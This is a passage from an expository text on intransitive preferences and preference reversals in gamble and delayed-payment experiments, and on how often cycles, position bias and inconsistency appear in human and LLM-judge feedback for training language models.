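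The 90% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the cutoff must have counted more than half of the pairs as fast for at least some people. Cycles made up entirely of fast pairs were 14% of the possible cycles in Kalenscher's experiment. Five gambles form ten pairs and 37 possible cycles, and if only five of the pairs are fast, at most three of the cycles, or 8%, can be entirely fast.

The full method is stricter. Two people from Kalenscher's experiment show the difference.

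| | Participant 26 | Participant 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices in the cycle | 55%, 80% and 60% | 65%, 90% and 60% |
| Pairs that met the condition | Two of three | Three of three |
| Conclusion | Noise remains possible | Cyclic preference |

Participant 27 preferred a 41% chance of $400 to a 38% chance of $425, and the 38% chance of $425 to a 35% chance of $450. But they also preferred the 35% chance of $450 to the 41% chance of $400. The most frequent cycles in the two experiments had this form, in which people accepted a series of small trades between probability and payoff but reversed them when they were combined into one large trade.

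| | Davis-Stober's data | Kalenscher's data |
|---|---|---|
| Choices for which the method could identify a preference | 57% | 77% |
| Possible cycles with a preference identified for every pair | 21% | 54% |
| Share of those that violated transitivity | 19.24% | 13.83% |
| Share of majority cycles that the method confirmed | 19% | 40% |

The third row gives the revealed violation rates, averaged across people. Individual rates ranged from 2% to 40% in Davis-Stober's data and from zero to 50% in Kalenscher's. Confirmed violations were a much smaller share of all possible cycles, very roughly 4% and 6% respectively.

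Alós-Ferrer and colleagues overstate this when they call it conclusive evidence of intransitive preferences. The proof concerns a person's true choice probabilities and response times, but Kalenscher's experiment estimated them from only 20 choices per pair. A pair meets the condition if one gamble stays level or ahead throughout a running count of the 20 choices, taken from fastest to slowest. For someone who is indifferent between the two gambles and chooses at random, this happens about 35% of the time. When all three pairs in a triple meet the condition by chance, a quarter of the resulting triples will be cycles.

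Most participants were clearly not choosing at random, since the method identified preferences more often than it would have from random choices. But some of the violations could still be due to chance, so the true rates could be lower than those reported.

The method also assumes that people choose quickly because they strongly prefer one option. But a person who follows a simple rule may choose quickly whether or not they care much about the outcome. Someone who ignores small differences in probability could pass the test for every pair in a cycle and still regret the cycle when they noticed it. With enough data, the method would rule out noise as the cause of the cycle, but it couldn't distinguish a cyclic preference from a systematic error.

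### Ignoring small differences or weighing them

Ranyard and colleagues compare two explanations of how people arrive at their cycles. In one, the person ignores differences below a threshold, as in the lexicographic semiorder, but with some randomness. In the other, called the additive difference model, the person always weighs the difference in chance against the difference in prize, but the felt size of a difference isn't proportional to its real size.

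The three gambles in the running example can show how weighing differences in chance against differences in prize produces a cycle. A offers a 30% chance of $50, B a 36% chance of $45, and C a 42% chance of $40. Suppose a difference in chance counts for the square of its size in percentage points, and each dollar of difference in prize counts for 10.

| Pair | Advantage in chance | Advantage in prize | Choice |
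|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | B, 6² = 36 | A, 5 × 10 = 50 | A |
| B or C | C, 6² = 36 | B, 5 × 10 = 50 | B |
| A or C | C, 12² = 144 | A, 10 × 10 = 100 | C |

This person makes the same choices as someone who ignores six-point differences, but they have taken everything into account, so it would be harder to tell them they had overlooked something.

Ranyard and colleagues fitted both models to the data from Tversky's students and from four later versions of his experiment. For two thirds of the participants for whom the models made predictions, one of the two models fitted well, and fitted best, in a form that violates weak stochastic transitivity. For about 20% of all participants, the additive difference model did significantly better than the threshold model, in a form that violates one of the two conditions. For most people whose choices strongly supported that form, Bayes factors also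 counted strongly against transitive models.

This is good evidence that at least some people compare gambles one attribute at a time instead of giving each gamble a value. It is weaker evidence about how many people have cyclic preferences, because a model that allows cycles can fit well even when a transitive model does too. For example, Iverson and Falmagne found that a transitive model acceptably fitted the choices of five of Tversky's students, and Ranyard and colleagues found that an intransitive additive difference model did too.

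With choices like these, the conclusion depends on which side has the burden of proof. Regenwetter and colleagues want evidence of intransitivity "beyond a reasonable doubt" and prefer the simplest model that fits, so they keep transitivity. Ranyard and colleagues want to explain how people choose, so they prefer the model that fits best. The standard hardly matters for the students in Birnbaum's experiments who repeated a cycle dozens of times.

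### From designed gambles to ordinary choices

Almost every experiment here used gambles designed to produce cycles. Tversky's gambles change in small, even steps, so each trade looks minor until the steps add up. He also screened his participants, sending home ten of the original 18 students. If those ten were all transitive, his count of five violations is 28% of the 18, and Iverson and Falmagne's count of one is 6%. Regenwetter and colleagues also found one violation among 18 students, without screening.

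Few ordinary choices are arranged like this. Someone choosing a flat or a job usually compares options that differ unevenly on many attributes, with some differences too large to ignore. Persistent cycles are therefore probably rarer in everyday life than the 3% found in Birnbaum's larger study. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments tested students choosing between gambles for small prizes.

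A learner can reasonably assume at first that a new cycle is a slip or a change of mind. But it should investigate further when the options differ by small steps along a trade-off, such as a little more money for a little more travel. It can ask the three questions twice in one sitting, with other questions in between, and record the order and timing of the answers as well as the totals. If the same cycle comes back, the learner should ask the person about it before averaging it out.

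## Whether choosing, pricing and rating reveal the same preference

The experiments on individual cycles all asked people to choose between options. A learner could also ask them to price each option or rate it out of ten. If people have a settled order of preference, every way of asking should reveal the same order, a requirement economists call procedure invariance. People's prices violate this requirement so regularly that a learner combining prices with choices can find a cycle in someone whose choices are transitive.

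### The likely bet and the long shot

Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, used a typical pair of bets:

- The likely bet gives an 80% chance of £12.
- The long shot gives a 25% chance of £50.

Most people choose the likely bet over the long shot. But when asked how much cash each bet is worth to them, most of the same people name a higher amount for the long shot. This is called a preference reversal. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the likely bet higher, is much rarer.

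Suppose someone chooses the likely bet but prices it at £9 and the long shot at £18. Judging by these prices, they would take the long shot over £12 in cash, and £12 over the likely bet. Their direct choice completes the cycle:

long shot over £12, £12 over likely bet, likely bet over long shot

The person made only the last of these choices. The other two are inferred from prices, which is sound only if pricing and choosing give the same order (procedure invariance). So the person might choose in a cycle, or pricing and choosing might give different orders.

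### From students to casino gamblers

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported the effect in 1971. In their first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in six pairs and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. No money depended on their answers. Of the students, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the likely bet.

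Lichtenstein and Slovic then repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where 44 gamblers staked their own money. Those who chose the bet more likely to win still usually priced the long shot higher, so the effect isn't limited to students answering questions about imaginary bets.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott expected the effect to disappear, or at least shrink, under stricter conditions. In their 1979 experiment, 44 people answered hypothetical questions and another 46 answered for real money. When people chose the likely bet, they put a higher price on the long shot 56% of the time in the hypothetical group and 70% of the time in the real-money group, so paying people did not remove the effect.

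Experiments with real money usually encourage honest prices through a procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak proposed in 1964. The person owns a bet and names the lowest price they would accept for it. The experimenter then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the price, the person sells the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise, they play it. Someone who values a bet at £9 might miss an offer of £10 if they name £12, or have to sell for £7 if they name £6. Naming £9 is therefore best, at least for someone who follows expected utility theory.

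Economists later showed that people who violate expected utility theory's independence axiom might do better by naming a false price. But reversals also appeared in experiments that replaced this pricing procedure. *Preference Reversals: Time and Again* (Alós-Ferrer, Granić, Kern and Wagner, 2016) reports rates of 40% to 80% for the usual reversal in most experiments and 5% to 30% for the opposite one.

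### Sorting reversals with a cash amount

When people choose between delayed payments, such as $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, they tend to choose the sooner one but say the later one is worth more cash today. In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) looked for the cause of such reversals, with both bets and delayed payments, by adding a fixed amount of cash as a third option.

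1. Each person chooses between the two payments, names a cash price for each, and chooses between each payment and a fixed amount of cash.
2. The researchers pick out the reversals in which the fixed amount lies between the two prices. For example, the cash might be $1,250, with prices of $1,150 for the sooner payment and $1,300 for the later one.
3. They compare the choices with the prices. If the prices are right, the person should take the later payment over the cash, and the cash over the sooner payment.

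If the person does so, their choices form a cycle, so the preference is intransitive. If not, at least one price disagrees with their choices. *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals* (Li and Loomes, 2022) reproduces the counts for delayed payments.

| Later payment or cash | Sooner payment or cash | Diagnosis | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later payment | Cash | Intransitive choices | 16 (15%) |
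| Cash | Cash | Later payment overpriced | 57 (55%) |
| Later payment | Sooner payment | Sooner payment underpriced | 12 (12%) |
| Cash | Sooner payment | Both prices wrong | 19 (18%) |

Tversky and colleagues applied the method to bets and attributed nearly two thirds of reversals to overpricing of the long shot and at most 10% to intransitivity. The rest involved underpricing of the likely bet. They concluded that reversals come mainly from a failure of procedure invariance.

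Li and Loomes object that the method leaves out too much. It diagnoses only the 104 of 296 reversals for delayed payments in which the fixed amount fell between the two prices. It also can't detect overpricing of the sooner payment or underpricing of the later one.

They illustrate the problem with a person whose choices imply that the later payment is worth £925 today and the sooner one £875, but who overprices both, at £1,250 and £1,150. The method uses only cash amounts between the two prices, such as £1,200, which the person would take over either payment. The method would therefore report only that the person had overpriced the later payment. But if the person also usually chooses the sooner payment over the later one, an offer of £900 would reveal a cycle, because the person would take the later payment over £900, and £900 over the sooner payment.

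### Cycles without any prices

If reversals come from intransitive preferences, they should also show up when people only make choices. *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 1991) tested this on 200 people. One set of options contained a 30% chance of £18, a 60% chance of £8, and £4 for certain. The usual reversal corresponds to choosing the 60% chance over the 30% chance, £4 over the 60% chance, and the 30% chance over £4. Regret theory allows this cycle but not the opposite one.

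Each person made choices for five of the ten sets. Depending on the set, between 14% and 29% of people chose in a cycle. 98 people had cycles only in the predicted direction, 19 only in the opposite direction, and 11 in both directions, while 72 had no cycles.

The design also dealt with the objection that people might treat the whole experiment as a single large gamble, because experimenters usually pay out on one randomly selected question. Someone who did so would have no reason to prefer one direction of cycle to the other, since both give the same chance of ending up with each of the three gambles.

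Loomes and colleagues argued that random error couldn't explain the imbalance either, but Birnbaum and Schmidt showed that it could if people made errors more often on some questions than on others. An example from Loomes and Pogrebna suggests why error rates might differ with these bets. A person values the two bets equally and a cash offer slightly more. They choose the likely bet over the cash only 7% of the time, but the long shot is harder to judge, so they choose it over the cash 27% of the time. The predicted cycle then has a probability of 12.6% and the opposite one 2.6%, a ratio of about five to one. In the 1991 experiment, the 1,000 sets of three choices included 169 predicted cycles and 35 opposite ones, also about five to one. Without repeated questions, we can't tell from these counts how many people had intransitive preferences.

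### Repeating the choices

Loomes returned to the problem with Ganna Pogrebna, this time repeating every question. In their second experiment, 184 people chose between each bet and each of eight cash amounts from £4 to £11, four times per amount. If someone usually takes the long shot over £6 but usually takes £7 over the long shot, they value it at about £6.50. The participants also chose between the two bets eight times, and stated the cash value of each bet four times by moving a slider.

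| | Likely bet | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Average value inferred from choices | £8.18 | £6.55 |
| Average stated value | £8.87 | £18.32 |

The stated values produced 117 usual reversals and one opposite reversal, while the values inferred from choices produced only 12 usual reversals and one opposite. Even the 12 aren't strong evidence of intransitivity. Four times as many people mostly chose the likely bet as mostly chose the long shot, so the usual reversal had four times as many chances to occur. It occurred for 8% of the people who mostly chose the likely bet, and the opposite reversal occurred for 3% of those who mostly chose the long shot, rates low enough that noise could explain them.

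The stated values are much harder to reconcile with the choices. Eighty-five people valued the long shot above £12, which is more than the likely bet could pay, but chose the likely bet all eight times. Repetition should have averaged out any careless answers, and regret theory can't explain reversals this extreme.

For bets, most reversals come from pricing, as Tversky and colleagues said. They also said that people underprice the likely bet, but people in the experiment slightly overpriced it, stating higher values for both bets than their choices implied.

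### Payments at different dates

Li and Loomes used the same method for delayed payments and got a very different result. Their main analysis covers 102 people who chose four times between £1,600 in a year and a half and £2,500 in five years. They also chose between each payment and cash amounts from £400 to £1,400, and stated what each payment was worth today. All the payments were hypothetical.

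| | Usual reversals | Opposite reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Bets, stated values (184 people) | 117 | 1 |
| Bets, values inferred from choices | 12 | 1 |
| Delayed payments, stated values (102 people) | 47 | 1 |
| Delayed payments, values inferred from choices | 38 | 2 |

Most of the reversals for delayed payments remained when participants did not state prices. When the researchers ignored differences in value of £25 or less, there were still 29 reversals in the usual direction and one in the opposite direction. £25 is a small allowance for noise, because changing one of the 44 answers moves an inferred value by that much, and more than half of the participants gave inconsistent answers at three or more cash amounts.

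Even so, noise is an unlikely explanation. Of the 70 people who usually chose the sooner payment, 38 had a higher inferred value for the later one. If their preferences were transitive, noise could at worst make the inferred values uninformative, and about half would then contradict the direct choice. But the values were informative for the 20 people who usually chose the later payment, agreeing with the direct choice in 18 cases.

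This is good evidence of intransitive choice, although it comes from a single pair of imaginary payments. It also means a learner can't avoid the problem just by asking for choices instead of prices. People seem to rank two future payments differently when they compare each one with cash today than when they compare the two with each other.

Even the layout of the options affects what people choose. When the cash amounts appeared in an ordered list, people chose £400 today over the sooner payment 45 times out of 464. When each choice appeared separately, they did so 106 times. The lists produced almost the same number of reversals, with 40 in the usual direction and two in the opposite one.

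### Why the units of the answer matter

Tversky and colleagues explain reversals by scale compatibility. People give a feature of an option more weight when the feature and the answer are in the same units. Prices and prizes are both amounts of money, so people give the size of the prize more weight when pricing than when choosing.

A simple formula shows how a change in weight can reverse the order. Suppose a person scores each bet by

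score = w × ln(prize) + (1 − w) × ln(chance of winning)

where w is the weight on the prize. If w is 0.4 when the person chooses, the likely bet scores 0.86 and the long shot 0.73, so they take the likely bet. If w rises to 0.6 when they name a price, the likely bet scores 1.40 and the long shot 1.79, so the long shot gets the higher price. Each set of scores is transitive, and the cycle appears only when the learner combines them.

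Another explanation is that people are unsure what a bet is worth. A sensible price for the long shot could be anywhere from nothing to £50, but for the likely bet it can't exceed £12. People who are unsure can therefore name a higher price for the long shot than for the likely bet.

Both explanations predict fewer of the usual reversals if people answer in probabilities instead of money. *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals* (Collins and James, 2015) tested this on 60 people. In the money version, people owned a bet and named the lowest price they would accept for it. In the probability version, they owned some cash and named the lowest chance of winning a prize that they would accept in exchange. Collins and James also fitted a model of noisy choice to each person's answers to see how many reversals noise alone would produce.

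| | Usual reversals | Predicted from noise | Opposite reversals | Predicted from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in money | 45% | 21% | 3% | 20% |
| Answers in probabilities | 17% | 23% | 10% | 10% |

Asking for answers in probabilities instead of money reduced the total rate of reversals from about 48% to 27%, and noise can roughly account for those that remained. For answers in money, the noise model predicts a total of 41%, fairly close to the observed 48%, but it divides the reversals evenly between the two directions. Noise can therefore explain why many reversals happen, but it is the units that explain why almost all of them favour the long shot. The comparison is imperfect because the later choices in the probability version used bets built from people's own answers.

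Asking people to value bets in probabilities instead of money can make the opposite reversal more common than the usual one. When Butler and Loomes asked for values in money in an earlier experiment, 50% of answers showed the usual reversal and 1% the opposite. When they asked what chance of a larger prize would be as good as each bet, 5% showed the usual reversal and 18% the opposite. Collins and James asked a similar question and found about 16% of each, so the opposite pattern is less dependable than the usual one.

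In Collins and James's experiment, people's answers agreed with their choices more often when they answered in probabilities than when they answered in money, so there were fewer reversals. But their probability answers were less consistent with one another, and ranked an obviously worse option above a better one more often than their money answers did. Fewer reversals therefore don't make probability answers a better measure of preference.

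### What decision times add

People choose slowly between options they value similarly, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used this in their 2016 experiments to separate noise from overpricing. If noise in people's prices helps cause reversals, reversals should be most common when the bets are close in value, because a small error is then enough to switch their order. Choices that lead to reversals should therefore be slow, and in the first experiment they were.

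If people overprice the long shot, the time they take to choose should depend on which bet they prefer, even when their prices and choices agree. Someone who chooses the likely bet and also prices it higher must like it a lot more, since the long shot's price is inflated, so they should choose quickly. Someone who chooses the long shot and prices it higher may like the two bets almost equally, because overpricing helps the long shot get the higher price even when the preference for it is slight. Among people whose prices and choices agreed, those who chose the long shot did take longer.

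In the second experiment, people ranked the bets instead of pricing them. The usual reversals became rare, as expected if overpricing causes them. The remaining reversals still came with slower choices, which suggests that noise causes some reversals even without pricing.

These results fit the idea that noise and overpricing together cause reversals. They don't show that reversals happen only when people are nearly indifferent, since the 85 people in Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment chose the likely bet every time and still priced the long shot far too high to be consistent with those choices.

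### Preferences that people construct

Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people often work out a preference when asked, rather than reporting one they already have. The question affects which features they consider and how they combine them. Psychologists call this constructed preference.

The idea is compatible with people answering consistently within each method. In Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment, someone who stated a high value for one long shot almost always stated a high value for another. The rank correlation between the two was 0.92, where 1 means that both questions put people in exactly the same order. People's choices were also stable, but the correlation between the stated value of a long shot and its value inferred from the same person's choices was only 0.17.

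Researchers don't yet know how people arrive at their prices. One theory is that people start from the top prize and adjust downwards, but not far enough. That would explain why the long shot, with its £50 prize, gets such a high price. But if each person adjusted by a similar proportion every time, those who priced the long shot unusually high should also price the likely bet unusually high, and the correlation between the two prices was only 0.28.

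People may use yet another method to produce ratings. A score out of ten isn't in pounds, so scale compatibility gives no reason to expect them to put extra weight on the prize. Researchers have also found reversals between prices and ratings, and similar disagreements when people value states of health. The ratings and rankings that annotators give as feedback for language models can also conflict.

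If people construct their answers, we can't assume that choices show their true preferences and that prices distort them. Li and Loomes compare the interest rates that each method implies. The average values inferred from choices imply that people would need a return of 49% a year to wait for the sooner payment and 23% for the later one. Their average stated values imply 18% and 11%, which are closer to the returns people accept in ordinary economic life. Stated values may be the more sensible guide for delayed payments.

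### Combining the answers

A learner that receives both prices and choices should record which kind of question produced each answer. If it converts every answer into a comparison and discards the source, it will mistake a difference between the two kinds of question for a cyclic preference.

It can then model each kind of question separately:

answer = preference + effect of the question + noise

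With enough answers, the learner can estimate how much the effects of pricing and choosing differ. It can't identify which of them is distorting the preference, because overvaluing the long shot when pricing would produce the same difference as undervaluing it when choosing. A developer has to decide which kind of question to trust, which is another normative assumption of the sort Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

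This correction also works better for groups than for individuals. Dividing every stated value for the long shot by 2.8 would make their average match the one Loomes and Pogrebna inferred from choices. But the correlation was only 0.17, so the corrected value would often be wrong for a particular person.

The learner could instead rely on one kind of question, preferably the one closest to the decision it will make. A system that picks between two flights for someone should learn from choices between flights. If it has to decide how much to spend, it can infer a value from repeated choices between a flight and different amounts of money. This takes many questions, and people may start thinking in prices if they notice what the questions are for. In a small 1990 experiment by Bostic and colleagues, hiding the sequence of choices among unrelated questions reduced reversals. But relying on choices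 alone wouldn't remove the cycles that Li and Loomes found.

When a mistake would be serious, it is safer to treat disagreement between the methods as uncertainty about what the person wants. For the average person in Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment, the likely bet is worth between £8 and £9 by either method, while the long shot is worth about £7 by one and £18 by the other. A system acting for this person could sell the long shot for £20 and refuse an offer of £5 without knowing which value is right. At £10 the two methods disagree, so the system should show the person both answers and ask. Averaging the two values would give about £12, which neither method supports, and the system would turn down the £10 without asking.

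For most purposes, a sensible default is to learn from choices that resemble the decisions the system will face, and to check the important ones by also asking for a price or a rating. The check is most useful for bets with a small chance of a large payoff and for payments far in the future, where the answers are most likely to differ.

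## How often cycles and reversals appear in feedback for language models

In the experiments on gambles, researchers asked each person about the same few options many times. Developers who collect feedback for language models usually spread their budget over as many prompts as possible, so very little of this feedback could reveal a cycle, even if cycles are common.

### Why most datasets can't contain a cycle

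Many datasets have only two responses per prompt, often with only one annotator for each pair, so they can't contain cycles, which require at least three responses. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for example, three to five people compared two models' responses to each prompt. The annotators could disagree, but their choices couldn't form a cycle.

Comparing more responses doesn't always make cycles detectable. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembles 1.3 million comparisons of long answers to 300,000 questions. More than 95% of the comparisons come from SHP-2, a collection of comments from Reddit and Stack Exchange. In SHP-2, one comment counts as preferred to another if it was posted later and has a higher score. Each comment has one posting time and one score, so these labels can't form a cycle even if the voters' preferences do.

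Sampling can also hide cycles, because a cycle among three responses is detectable only if the sample includes all three pairs. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) generated five responses to each instruction, which gives ten pairs, but its human annotators saw only 500 of about 46,500 pairs. A random sample of that size has about a 6% chance of including all three pairs for at least one set of three responses.

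Comparisons that form a complete loop, such as A with B, B with C, and C with A, can't show that one person's preferences are cyclic if different people made them. To detect both cycles and reversals, the same annotator must compare every pair among three or more responses, then repeat the comparisons later.

### Cycles in language models that act as judges

Developers often use language models in place of human annotators. Cycles are easier to count in these models' verdicts because a program can ask them about every pair. The verdicts are about other models' answers, whereas Chawla and colleagues tested what language models themselves prefer.

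Jahan and colleagues counted only complete three-way cycles. They asked each judge three times about each pair and took the majority answer. GPT-4o's choices formed a cycle in 4.7% of cases, Llama 4 Scout's in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's in 15.3%. The researchers don't give the number of cases, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for these rates.

They also treated a set of three as untestable when the first two answers ruled out a cycle. If the judge picks B over both A and C, for example, the choice between A and C can't complete a cycle. Excluding such sets raises the cycle rate. A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in 25% of all sets of three, but in 50% of the sets where a cycle is still possible after two answers.

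*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) used a broader definition, under which a judge is intransitive if it prefers A to B and B to C but doesn't prefer A to C, so a tie between A and C would count. On UltraFeedback, the rate of intransitivity was 10.8% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 7.6% for the 70-billion-parameter version.

The way ties are counted can greatly change the measured rate of intransitivity. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used two GPT models as judges to compare the answers that four groups of three models gave to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval. They averaged each judge's preference over both orders of the answers. In their main analysis, they counted a preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, and ties that didn't fit a ranking as intransitive.

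| Judge | Intransitive, near-even preferences count as ties | Intransitive, no tie threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0% to 8.5% | 0.25% to 2.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9% to 22.9% | 0.25% to 2.0% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo looks very intransitive in one column and almost perfectly transitive in the other. It tended to favour answers because of their position, so averaging its preferences over the two orders often gave a value close to 50%.

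The rate of intransitivity also depends on group size. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts a whole group of responses as intransitive if any three of them are. If a judge picked the winner of each pair at random, 25% of groups of three would be intransitive, as would 63% of groups of four and 88% of groups of five. It is hard to interpret a rate without knowing the group size and how ties were treated.

### Position and changing criteria

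Most of GPT-4-Turbo's intransitive verdicts came from instructions where the order of the answers affected its choice. In the group of three similar models, Xu and colleagues found 217 instructions on which swapping the answers never changed GPT-4-Turbo's preference. Only one of these produced an intransitive result, compared with 67 of the other 588. The researchers conclude that position can't be the only cause of intransitivity, but in this group only one instruction supports that conclusion.

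Removing the effect of position doesn't guarantee transitive verdicts. When the judge had to explain its reasoning before answering, its verdicts depended less on position, but the number of intransitive results rose from 68 to 153.

Judges may be inconsistent because they apply different criteria to different pairs, which Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) call situational preference in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* They had judges compare every pair among six answers, in both orders. Asking a judge to write its own scoring criteria first reduced the share of pairs with conflicting verdicts by 16% and the number of changes needed to produce a consistent ranking by 11%. This fits their explanation, but most of the inconsistency remained. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judges they tested, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases.

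Replacing one of three options can also reverse a judge's preference between the other two. Tripathi and colleagues asked Llama 3 models to rank three responses, then replaced one response. The models reversed the order of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the model and where the replacement appeared. Counting cycles in pairwise comparisons would not detect these reversals.

### How the baseline changes a ranking

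AlpacaEval ranks language models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of one baseline model. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models using each of them in turn as the baseline. Only four models kept the same position in all 20 rankings, and on average two rankings matched in 61% of positions.

These shifts don't require cycles, and the researchers found none in the models' overall win rates. For example, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of the comparisons between them. But GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time and GPT-4o beat it 68% of the time, so GPT-4-Turbo ranks higher when Claude 3 Opus is the baseline. A Bradley-Terry model would have predicted 68% for both.

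Chance probably explains some of the shifts too. The models' win rates on the AlpacaEval leaderboard differed by less than three percentage points on average, which is a small gap for a test with 805 instructions.

The researchers recommend comparing every pair of models and fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the results. With a correction for answer length, this method put 13 of 190 pairs in a different order from a ranking based on human votes, down from 17. The improvement is modest, but the method also avoids an arbitrary choice of baseline.

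### What is known about human annotators

No one appears to have published a count of cycles within one annotator's comparisons of language models' responses. Huang and colleagues say human feedback often contains cyclic patterns, but they cite Tversky's experiment on gambles and a paper by Munos and colleagues, whose cyclic population is a constructed example. Better benchmark scores from models that can represent cycles also don't show how often one annotator's comparisons form them.

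Feng and colleagues, who also tested human judges, provide the closest measurement. On complex tasks, about a third of the pairs received conflicting verdicts when their order was reversed. Fitting all 30 verdicts on a question into one ranking, with ties allowed, would have required changing 6.5 of them on average.

Most of those changes come from conflicting verdicts on the same pair, not from cycles. Six answers form 15 pairs, and each pair with conflicting verdicts needs at least one change. If a third of the pairs conflict, they account for about five of the 6.5 changes. The other 1.5 could come from cycles or from inconsistent ties, as when A is judged equal to B and B equal to C, but A better than C.

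*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports how often people make the same choice twice. Participants compared two responses to a question from their own ChatGPT history. Only one response used stored information about them. Three days later, ten of the participants judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

| First answer | Preferred the same response again |
|---|---|
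| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| Total | 51 of 75 (68%) |

The other 24 answers weren't necessarily reversals, because participants could also say that the responses were about the same. With 75 answers, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, and probably more because the answers came from only ten people. The difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance.

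Still, 68% agreement with one's own earlier answers is low. Feng and colleagues cite agreement rates between different annotators of 66% for AlpacaFarm and 63% for MT-Bench, two widely used evaluations. The tasks and the treatment of ties differ, but people may agree with their own earlier answers only slightly more often than they agree with other annotators. Some of the disagreement that developers attribute to different values may come from annotators whose own answers change from day to day.

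Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether annotators are consistent before combining their answers. When they removed the least consistent annotators, the majority view on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale. The filtered labels aren't necessarily closer to what people want, because filtering could also remove a group with different values.

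### Ratings against rankings

In an early study, Bansal and colleagues measured whether ratings and pairwise choices put the same responses in the same order. Some annotators rated each response from 1 to 7, while others chose between two responses or called them equal. The researchers compared each choice with the order implied by the ratings.

| | People, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 42,000 pairs |
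|---|---|---|
| Same result | 41% | 42% |
| A tie by one method only | 45% | 49% |
| Opposite preferences | 14% | 9% |

The paper reports that ratings and rankings disagree about 60% of the time, but most of those disagreements involve a tie, and outright reversals are much rarer. However, unrelated ratings and rankings would still have agreed by chance on 33% of pairs for people and 38% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the observed agreement isn't much higher.

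Thirteen people gave the ratings and another thirteen made the choices, so the figures combine differences between methods with differences between people. They aren't evidence that individuals reverse their preferences. The difference between scoring and choosing may not be the main cause of the disagreement, because even when annotators scored two responses side by side, the results disagreed with the separate ratings 58% of the time.

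The researchers suggest that people attend to different qualities when they rate responses than when they choose between them. They write in their abstract that raters favour denser responses, but in one of their examples the raters penalised a response for its density and the people choosing preferred it. So, unlike prices for long shots, these ratings haven't been clearly shown to be biased in one direction.

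Which language model looked better also depended on whether people chose between responses or rated them. When people chose, training a reward model on choices produced a gain of 11 percentage points over the original model, compared with 5 for training on ratings. When people gave ratings, the gains were about 4 points for training on choices and 5 for training on ratings.

Later work by Tripathi and colleagues helps explain the ties. They had language models judge pairs of responses that followed the instructions equally well. The judges gave both responses the same score 85% to 93% of the time, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. In another test, the researchers rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its facts. This changed the judge's preference in about 35% of direct comparisons but only 9% of comparisons based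 on scores. Direct comparison seems to magnify small differences in style, at least for these judges.

### What random slips would produce

Retest results give a rough estimate of how many cycles to expect from slips alone. If someone has a fixed order and the same slip rate, e, on every pair, the chance of a cycle among three options is e(1 − e). The chance of a changed answer on retest in Birnbaum's model is 2e(1 − e), so slips should produce cycles half as often as they produce changed answers.

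In the memory study, 32% of answers changed. If slips caused all the changes, the slip rate would be 20%, and an annotator with perfectly transitive preferences would produce a cycle in 16% of sets of three comparisons. That is a slightly higher rate than Jahan and colleagues found for any of the judges they tested.

The same formula gives the slip rate that would explain each judge's cycles, treating the reported rates as shares of all sets of three.

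| Judge | Observed cycles | Slip rate needed | Answers that would change on a retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 5% | 9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.2% | 14% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.3% | 19% | 31% |

These slip rates are plausible. When Feng and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, the verdict of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model in the same family, changed 25% of the time. Slips could therefore produce the observed cycles even without a cyclic preference.

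But the comparison can't show that slips caused them, because a judge's errors aren't always random. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model changed its verdict 76% of the time when the two answers swapped places. A judge choosing at random between the first answer, the second and a tie would change at most 67% of the time, so the model must often have favoured a position. Asking a judge the identical question again isn't a good test either, because a model set to minimise randomness may repeat its mistake.

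For people, an expected cycle rate of 16% is probably too high. Some participants may have changed their minds during the three days, which wouldn't create a cycle within either session. Slips are also more likely between responses of similar quality. If the slip rate is 25% for responses next to each other in the person's ranking and 10% for the best compared with the worst, the expected cycle rate falls to 11%.

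A cycle that appears in two sessions would be more informative than one seen once. With a slip rate of 20%, an annotator with transitive preferences would show the same cycle in both sessions only 1.7% of the time, or in about 17 of 1,000 sets. If 3% of the true preferences were cyclic, as Birnbaum estimated for gambles, the expected number would rise to about 25. Random variation of four or five either way could hide much of that difference, even though the study would need 6,000 comparisons.

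## Whether to trust what people say or what they do

Annotators lose nothing when they pick the response they like less, which may help explain why a third of their answers changed within three days. One proposal is to learn instead from what people do, because they lose time, money or health when they make bad choices in everyday life.

### Samuelson's case for watching choices

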